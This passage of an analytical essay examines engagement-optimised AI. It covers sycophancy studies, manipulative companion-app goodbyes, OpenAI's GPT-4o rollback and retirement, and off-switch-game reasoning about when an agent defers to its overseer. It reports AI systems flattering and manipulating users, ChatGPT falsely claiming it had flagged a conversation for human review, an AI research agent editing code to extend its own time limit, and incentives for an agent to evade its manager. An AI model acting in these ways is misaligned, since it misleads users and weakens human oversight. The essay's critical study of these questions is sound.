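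| Campaigns: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Posts: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Posts: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's most striking claim, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen's social media posts. After training, the rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts. Llama's flagged posts fell from about 80 to 57, which was still more than the trained Qwen produced. Training for approval therefore doesn't always increase disinformation, and the choice of model made as much difference as the training.

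"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. The judge flagged any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source article. In one example, a trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article had reported at least 78. Even small errors like this matter in news about a bombing. But the rule would also flag a correct figure from another source, and it would miss an invented quotation. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with human ones on 20 posts and found two disagreements. That sample is too small to confirm rates as low as 2% or 5%.

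The matching gain in engagement was an excess win rate of 7.5%. Simulated users chose between posts from Qwen's trained and untrained versions, and they picked the trained version's posts about 57.5% of the time, which is 7.5 points above an even split. Those posts wouldn't necessarily get 7.5% more likes on a real platform, where they would compete with thousands of others.

The other pairs of figures in the paper's abstract are less sound because they combine results from different models or training methods. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain came from training Llama with text feedback and the rise from training Qwen with the plain method, which increased Qwen's vote share by only 2.4%. For sales, the abstract pairs Llama's 6.3% gain under the plain method with the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation under text feedback. Llama's misrepresentation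 rose by 5.7% under the plain method.

The details also fit the idea of a bargain less well than the title suggests. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57% under the plain method, from about 9 pitches to 15, yet its win rate hardly changed. The training may have made it less careful, or the difference may be noise in a small count.

El and Zou repeated their experiments with a second simulated audience. The first audience's members had short biographies, and some were film characters. The second's were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in the city or the country. Populist language and misrepresentation rose with both audiences, but with the second, disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The rise in populist language is probably the most reliable result, since it appeared with both models,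 both methods and both audiences, and the judge flagged hundreds of statements rather than a few dozen. It is also the least clearly harmful of the five, because a candidate can promise to "fight for the people" without lying.

To test whether real people shared the simulated customers' tastes, the researchers showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products. Each pair had one pitch from Llama before training and one from Llama after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, very close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated audience. The reported significance test somewhat overstates the certainty of this result because it treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them.

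This is good evidence that a model can learn to write more appealing pitches from a simulated audience, but it doesn't show that people preferred the lies. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have contained any, so people must have preferred the pitches mostly for some other reason, such as livelier writing. El and Zou accept that real users might penalise invented claims, since users can check them against what they already know.

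When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but allowed the other two. An operator that sells training can evidently refuse certain uses, but this refusal depended on the task's subject and would not have stopped a misleading sales pitch.

### What real people reward

The strongest evidence that people like flattery comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

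Researchers collected about 3,000 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and more than 6,000 statements describing possibly harmful actions. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) gives the example of a user who kept someone waiting on a video call for 30 minutes to see that person suffer. Some models called this hurtful, while others suggested that the user was setting a boundary.

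The Reddit figure is weaker evidence of flattery than it appears. In the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, same title), the models could answer these posts only with a verdict of right or wrong. Readers had judged every writer in the set to be wrong, so a model answering at random would have sided with about half of them. Telling flattery from poor judgement would also require the models' verdicts on writers whom the readers had supported. The general requests for advice are better evidence because they include a human comparison. People endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was apparently 47 percentage points higher.

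The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The preprint reports that people who got the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or change. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and reported being 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

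A thumbs-up button would therefore have favoured the flattering chatbot, which left people less willing to mend their relationships. People were at least as likely to call that chatbot fair or objective as the critical one, so asking them whether they had been flattered might not have revealed the problem. A more neutral tone did not help either, as co-author Cinoo Lee explains in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. The effect depended on what the chatbot told people about their actions.

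But the experiment compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, which was told to treat people's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would enjoy that less than a balanced conversation, so the study may overstate flattery's advantage over good advice. The 13% is also based on what people said they would do, and nobody measured whether they came back.

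### Chatbots that discourage people from leaving

Researchers can measure attention more directly in companion apps, by timing how long people stay after saying goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps with 200 goodbyes each. GPT-4o simulated the users, chatting for four exchanges before saying it had to go. Two of the researchers then checked whether the app's reply used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking.

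Five of the apps used such tactics in 37.4% of replies on average. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Most often, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, it claimed that it would suffer if abandoned, or described grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never used these tactics. A companion app can evidently do without them, but one app is not enough to show that its legal form or purpose made the difference.

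In a separate experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When it wished them well, they averaged 0.23 messages after the goodbye and left after 16 seconds. When it replied that it had one more thing to say before they went, they averaged 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other tactics also prolonged the chats, but by less.

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the extra messages mainly to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. They also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative goodbye, and in about three-quarters the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many answered only to be polite. An operator that counted messages would have recorded all of this as higher engagement.

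The tactics could also drive users away later. In the final experiment, they made people more inclined to leave the app for good and to speak badly of it, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. Facebook's extra notifications had a similar delayed effect. However, appeals to curiosity put people off less than coercive messages did, so a company that tested many kinds of goodbye might settle on one that kept people in the conversation without annoying them enough to make them quit the app.

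### What would show that approval is the cause

The studies of real people show that flattery and emotional tactics can improve the numbers that companies collect, but not how the behaviour got into the products. Cheng and colleagues got GPT-4o to flatter people in their experiment by giving it an instruction, without retraining it. A company could do the same. The manipulative goodbyes could come from an app's instructions, from the way its users wrote their characters, or from romantic dialogue in the training data.

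Some of the flattery may also predate any training on users' ratings. In the politics setting, Llama already agreed with users a good deal before any training on simulated thumbs-ups. Williams and colleagues note that it is still unclear how much of a model's sycophancy comes from training on human feedback and how much from the text it was first trained on.

The simulations have the opposite weakness. They isolate training as the cause, because the researchers compared the same model before and after, but the audience's tastes were artificial. Research on models that mislead human raters comes closest to avoiding both weaknesses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others that Williams and colleagues cite, found that training on human feedback can lead models to convince people that wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right. The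 study included a test with real people, but they were judging answers rather than seeking help. That should have made them harder to exploit, since a model usually has no information about the particular person who will rate it, while a chat assistant may have details about its user's job, worries and habits.

An operator needs to know why a chatbot flatters people, because the cause determines the remedy. If an instruction causes the flattery, an engineer can delete the instruction the same day. If training on approval causes it, the company has to retrain the model or return to an earlier one, and the flattery may come back as long as training still uses the ratings. To find out whether training is the cause, a company could train two copies of a model identically, except that only one learns from its users' ratings, then compare how they treat people who want to hear something harmful.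 Outside researchers can't easily do this, because they have neither the ratings nor the users. OpenAI had both when it used thumbs-up data in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

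## How OpenAI noticed, reversed and finally withdrew GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for almost a year when the April update made it so flattering that OpenAI rolled the update back within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong, and journalists have since interviewed many of the staff involved. These sources make it an unusually good case for checking whether an operator could see what its system was doing, change it and get the result it wanted.

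### How OpenAI combined its reward signals

To turn a base model into a chat assistant, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring each response with several reward signals. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses the weight of each signal, much as X sets the weights in its ranking formula.

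The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company's account gives no weights, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. OpenAI might add the ratings signal with a weight of 0.3 and also make an unrelated change that halves the weight of the primary signal.

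| Changes made | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Ratings added | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Primary signal halved | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The honest reply still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering reply scores higher after both, because with these scores the honest reply stays ahead only while the primary signal has more than twice the weight of the ratings. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. It also evaluates the combined model, which should reveal a problem like this one if the evaluation can detect flattery.

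OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company thought each change may have contributed, though each had looked beneficial on its own. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that staff who examined the update reached a firmer conclusion, that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

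The new signal is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' preferences well before April. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. Staff called training on these choices "local user preference optimization", or LUPO, according to a Wall Street Journal article reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on such signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers and vote for one. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but the model's popularity led engineers to keep relying on them.

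### Why the review let the update through

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before a launch. Offline tests measured how well a model answered fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding. Safety tests could block a launch, but they checked mostly for direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, which they called a "vibe check". In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences between answers and how much they used it.

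For the April update, engineers made many candidate versions and kept a handful based on their intelligence and safety scores. A version known internally as HH stood out in the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The offline tests looked good too. But none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec included an explicit instruction not to flatter users, as Fortune pointed out. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

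In the vibe check, some of the expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. If the employees are right, OpenAI's staff had identified the fault before launch, and the decision-makers could have avoided it by believing them.

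OpenAI released HH because the users who had tried it liked it, and later admitted that this was the wrong call. Users' approval had already helped to train the model, so an A/B test that also measured approval was unlikely to reveal that the model had become too good at winning it.

### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended.

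Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with each conversation, to reduce the worst of the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they were trying not to cause new faults. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed a great many people to the update.

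Oddly, the public quickly disliked a model that test users had preferred. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical, and perhaps most people still liked HH. Flattery may also be easier to recognise in someone else's conversation. A person in an A/B test who is told their idea is brilliant may well agree, but on social media they could see ChatGPT telling other people the same thing.

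The rollback shows that OpenAI had the authority and the technical means to reverse a release quickly, but it was less successful at removing the sycophancy. The restored version, known as GG, dated from late March, and Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved at maths, science and coding. The company told users that they now had "more balanced responses", and these were presumably more balanced than HH's.

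### Harm that the metrics missed

Anyone could demonstrate April's flattery with a single question, but it was much harder for OpenAI to notice what happened to people over weeks of private conversation. It had some warning in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators searched conversations for things like fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

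The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, and OpenAI says this is an open question.

For nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT told one user, Allan Brooks, that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of the transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This suggests that the company had the means to detect the problem, though it doesn't show that anyone there saw such flags at the time.

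Brooks also tried to report it himself. ChatGPT falsely told him that it had marked the conversation for human review, which it could not do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who sent generic replies. One encouraged him to give a thumbs-down to any incorrect or problematic response. A thumbs-down rates a single message, so it could not have recorded how a month of such messages had affected him.

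Usage figures were also a poor guide to how people were doing. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them. But it gave OpenAI reason not to assume that people who came back more often were better off.

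After August 2025, OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Problems this rare would also disappear in any average.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it immediately cut off access to GPT-4o. Users protested so strongly that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. It did so within 24 hours, according to Gizmochina's *Over 22000 sign petition to save GPT-4o as OpenAI retires popular model* (2026).

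*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum about the chatbot, found that 27.2% of posts in the week after the launch expressed frustration with a version of the product, objected to losing GPT-4o or complained of missing conversations. The study labelled about 30% of those posts as also involving emotional engagement with ChatGPT, such as companionship or therapy. Attachment was therefore an important part of the backlash, but far from the only one.

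Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found two main reasons people were invested in it. Some had built their work around the model, and others had formed a bond with it. Being denied a choice then helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest. In a larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), posts about OpenAI's response and whether to trust it were about as common as posts about experiences with GPT-4o, at roughly 15% each.

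An operator can deal with some of these grievances by giving more notice or helping people move their work. But one user told Altman in an online question session that it felt as if a friend had died, and an operator has no such remedy for that.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence users to oppose its removal. This could happen even if OpenAI never trained GPT-4o to protect itself, as long as it trained the model to please people and then hesitated to remove it because they were pleased. But the protest posts are weak evidence that GPT-4o changed what its users wanted, because it may have given them something they had always wanted.

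OpenAI partly worked around the problem by sending some conversations to what it called safer models. The petition *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model* claimed that the company went further, and that its support staff had confirmed that messages went to GPT-5 even when a user selected GPT-4o. The extent of this rerouting is unclear, but it let OpenAI limit harm without taking the model away. It also gave users a reason to distrust the choice they had won back.

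Questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others in a livestreamed Q&A in late October. Altman acknowledged that the model was harming some users but promised that paying adults would keep it for the time being.

### The retirement in 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered improvements GPT-4o's users had asked for, such as more personality and control over warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

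That last figure probably understates how many people wanted GPT-4o. OpenAI offered it only to customers paying at least $20 a month, who had to find it in a submenu for every new chat. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima, pointed out that even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

The same article reported another reason, which OpenAI had left out of its announcement. According to people briefed on the decision, officials said in internal meetings that the company found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. By then OpenAI also faced 13 lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users, and the plaintiffs' lawyers claimed credit for the retirement. Low usage and the risk of harm are compatible explanations, since a harmful model is easier to withdraw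 once few people use it. But if the internal account is accurate, OpenAI had supplied GPT-4o for six months without being able to make it safe enough to keep.

In its *#KEEP4O COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking its promises and failing to give "plenty of notice". Gizmochina reported that a petition had over 22,000 signatures, and some subscribers cancelled. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that others tried to build their own versions of the model.

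Some of the protesters made a serious case. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. Sources' *OpenAI's 4o Valentine's breakup* reported that Fidji Simo, who led OpenAI's product work, said she had asked her team to study whether emotional attachment to AI is always bad, or whether people with plenty of human support tend to assume so. A company should want to know this before it removes a model that some people rely on, though OpenAI also stands to gain from a finding that attachment isn't always bad.

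This time OpenAI went ahead and withdrew GPT-4o from its own app, but some customers could still use it. Business and education customers kept it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, and software developers could still reach it through OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### Sycophancy in later models

After the April rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even if A/B test results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce small updates it would previously have released without comment.

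The company seems to have acted on the promised tests. When training GPT-5, it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on a fixed set of messages that might elicit flattery, where lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, while GPT-5's fast version scored 0.052, a 64% improvement, and its slower reasoning version scored 0.040.

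If OpenAI used the same scoring method in training and in the test, the result may partly show that GPT-5 had learned to score well by that method. The figures from real conversations are more convincing, because users wrote the messages. Sycophancy in those conversations was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI measured these figures itself and called them preliminary.

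Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. This matters because cases like Brooks's develop over many exchanges. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that an October update reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards for sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%.

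A model can be much less sycophantic than GPT-4o and still flatter users a lot. Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking* reported that Cheng and colleagues found GPT-5 and other models to be more sycophantic than people. In 2026, OpenAI was working to reduce "teaser-style" phrasing in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, according to TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says*. The companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues studied used similar appeals to curiosity to keep people talking.

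### The return of engagement targets

Reducing sycophancy may have hurt ChatGPT's growth, which slowed after the launch of GPT-5, a model users found colder. ChatGPT did not reach the billion weekly users that OpenAI's leaders had hoped for by the end of 2025. According to The Information, growth recovered in 2026, and the leaders told investors that this was because of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were warmer and better at workplace tasks. It is unclear how much the colder personality contributed to the slowdown, because users had also expected a bigger jump in ability from GPT-5 and Google was gaining ground.

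OpenAI's managers thought that personality mattered. In spring 2025 the company declared a "code orange", an internal emergency, over sycophancy, and in October it declared another over growth. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

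In December, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals included the one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, according to the Journal article that Low reproduces. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on such feedback and could now benefit from it. One person who had worked on GPT-4o recalled that it had produced a "wow" rise in daily users.

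This doesn't mean OpenAI was about to repeat the April update. The company said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too influential, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Even so, a test for flattery is most likely to block a model that users like, and a company trying to gain 5% more daily users will not welcome that result. The favourable GPT-5 figures also predate these targets and the warmer versions that followed.

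### How much control OpenAI had

The April rollback is only moderate evidence that OpenAI cared about harm and could act on that concern despite competition. OpenAI acted quickly and gave up a version that had brought test users back more often, but people were publicly mocking the flattery, and keeping that version might have hurt the company more than withdrawing it. When OpenAI had to choose between less sycophancy and GG's better maths and coding, it chose GG.

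GPT-5 is stronger evidence that OpenAI was willing to accept some commercial loss for safety. OpenAI trained its most important product of the year to flatter people less, and kept the safer model as the default when users complained. But it also restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and withdrew it for good only after the number using it had dwindled and OpenAI had warmer models to offer them. Turley's message suggests that competition limited what the company felt able to do, though it doesn't show that OpenAI would have kept a colder chatbot if its rivals had done the same.

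How long each model had been available also made a difference. OpenAI began to remove HH after only four days, before many people could have come to rely on it at work or in the evenings. GPT-4o had been in use for 15 months when OpenAI first tried to retire it, and the company took another six months to do so.

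## Whether people can oversee agents that act on their own

OpenAI took four days to start removing the update that had made GPT-4o so flattering. In that time, an agent that posts to an audience could publish hundreds of messages, and deleting them would not undo their effect on the people who had read them. An overseer therefore has to catch some of the agent's mistakes before it acts. Being able to stop the agent is not enough for this, and there are reasons to think the job gets harder as the agent becomes more capable.

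### What meaningful human control requires

Much of the thinking about how people can oversee autonomous agents comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapon systems. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) made an influential attempt to define the term, but there is still no agreed definition.

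Some argue that having a human present is not enough for control. Someone who only presses a button by reflex when a light goes on helps cause what follows, but has too little information and too few options to control it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a supervisor may achieve little when a system works at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in a situation and to the facts that bear on them, including in situations that haven't arisen yet. They give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. Its correct answers were no evidence that it was responding to the animals, because it had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf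 pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

An agent that runs a company's social media account could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a maker of camping stoves lets an agent write and publish posts and answer comments, and scores it on reach, the number of people who see the posts. For months the agent posts recipes, which increase reach because people share them, and which also happen to suit the company. Then it finds that a picture of a stove burning inside a closed tent gets twice as many views. The company has a strong reason not to publish this, since the fumes can kill, but the score measures only reach, so the agent publishes it.

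Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand it well enough to answer for what it does. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with physicians, quotes this requirement as "a proper moral understanding". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this to a drunk driver, who may be incapable of driving safely by the time of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. The stove company's marketing manager could be asleep when the tent picture goes out and still be responsible, if she chose reach as the score and knew what it might reward. If a supplier chose the score and neither the supplier nor the manager had thought about what it might reward, the condition isn't met, even if a contract names one of them as responsible.

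The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons a system must respond to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. If the stove company's owners cared about views and not about safety, an agent that pursued reach would respond very well to their reasons. The condition does require a response to the relevant moral reasons, which might rule out the owners' indifference, but people who accept the condition can still disagree about which moral reasons are relevant. They would also disagree about whether Facebook's feed should have tracked Zuckerberg's reasons or its users'.

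### What an overseer needs

Meaningful human control is a standard for the whole arrangement of people and machines. Sterz and co-authors ask what an individual overseer needs in order to be effective. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise their answer as four conditions, all of which must hold. The stove company's manager could fail to meet any of them:

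| Condition | What it requires | How the manager could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The means to step in | She can delete a post, but only the supplier can change the score |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise a risk and reduce it | She sees the posts and the view counts, but not the agent's private replies to customers |
| Self-control | Being in charge of her own actions, and not exhausted, for example | She reviews the day's 60 posts after eight hours of other work |
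| Fitting intentions | The motivation to do the job properly | Her bonus also depends on reach |

A stop button only gives overseers causal power, the ability to intervene. They also need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to use that power for its intended purpose. This is a particular problem for systems rewarded by attention, because a company may well judge the agent and its overseer by the same number. If the manager also gains from the tent picture, her approval adds little protection. Haugen suspected that bonuses had a similar effect at Facebook.

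Faas and colleagues also ran four workshops, each with three experts in psychology or computer science, who checked the marks that an AI system had given to students. Each person had a model solution and 20 minutes to check 82 answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's weak points or concentrated on borderline marks. The study was small and focused on how oversight feels, so it provides little evidence of how many errors people catch. But it shows that a full review quickly becomes impractical, even for experts with a model solution.

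### Whether an agent has a reason to defer

An overseer also needs the agent to let her step in. An agent that avoided her would bring operators closer to the more drastic loss of control, in which the system itself resists correction. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an agent would gain by letting a person stop it.

In their game, a robot is considering an action. It can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off, and being off is worth zero. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but isn't certain what that is.

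Suppose that the stove company's agent is like this robot, and that it has drafted a post with a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the company and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the manager stops only the bad posts, the agent's options are worth, on average:

acting without asking = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

deferring to the manager = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Switching itself off is worth 0, so the agent should defer. Deferring beats acting by 4, which is the average loss that the manager prevents. In general, the advantage of deferring over the next best option is:

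advantage = the smaller of (chance of good × average benefit) and (chance of bad × average harm)

Here that is the smaller of 6 and 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, this advantage is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The proof resembles a standard result in decision theory, that free information cannot make a rational person's choices worse on average. The manager's decision is free information about whether the post is good.

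The result changes if the company scores the agent on reach. Suppose the post earns 8 units of attention whether it would help or hurt the company. The agent gets 8 by acting. If it defers, the manager still stops 40% of such posts, so it gets an average of 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. The agent learns nothing from her decision about how many people would see the post. Being stopped only lowers its score, so it has no reason to defer.

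The company could also give the agent 8 units for every stopped post. The agent would then neither lose nor gain by deferring, and it could earn its 8 units by getting itself stopped. Soares and others met a similar limit in 2015. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's group could do was make an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

### What the game assumes

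The argument for deferring depends on the person knowing whether the action is good. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit by having chance set the action's value and letting the person, but not the robot, learn it. A real manager might not know that a stove in a tent is dangerous. The game also assumes that waiting doesn't reduce an action's value. If a delay would cut the value of a good post about the day's news from 10 to 2, deferring would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The agent would then serve the company better by publishing at once, which is worth 2.

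People make mistakes too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and should not let the toddler switch it off. In their model of human error, people are more likely to choose wrongly when less is at stake. The good and bad outcomes in the stove example are equally large, so the manager is as likely to stop a good post as to let a bad one through. If her error rate is *e* in both cases, deferring to her is worth 6 − 10*e*, and the agent does better by acting on its own when she is wrong more than 40% of the time.

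That limit gets stricter as the agent improves:

| Chance that a post is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect reviewer | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

With these payoffs, a reviewer is worth consulting only if she is wrong less often than the agent. But if the bad 1% of posts each cost the company 1,000 instead of 10, publishing without review would lose 0.1 per post on average, and even a reviewer who was wrong almost half the time would be worth consulting. So a very reliable agent whose rare failures are severe may still need an overseer who is wrong more often than it is.

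A more serious objection is that the robot defers because it is uncertain about what the person wants. As it becomes more certain, the advantage of deferring shrinks to nothing, so a confidently mistaken agent would gain nothing by deferring to the person who could correct it. The game also assumes that the person's judgement is fixed. An agent that could persuade the manager to approve more posts without improving them would have an influence incentive.

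The calculation shows that scoring an agent on reach would not discourage it from evading its manager if training happened to produce that behavior. It doesn't predict that the agent will evade its manager, because current agents may not work out expected values as the robot in the game does. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer for the research institute Data & Society, gives an example from tests of the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. It need not have wanted to escape control to do this, since the limit was keeping it from finishing the experiments.

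An operator can also prevent an agent from acting without permission. If the agent can't publish until the manager approves, it has to defer to her no matter what its score rewards, unless it can get around the restriction. The company then depends on how well she reviews the agent's posts.

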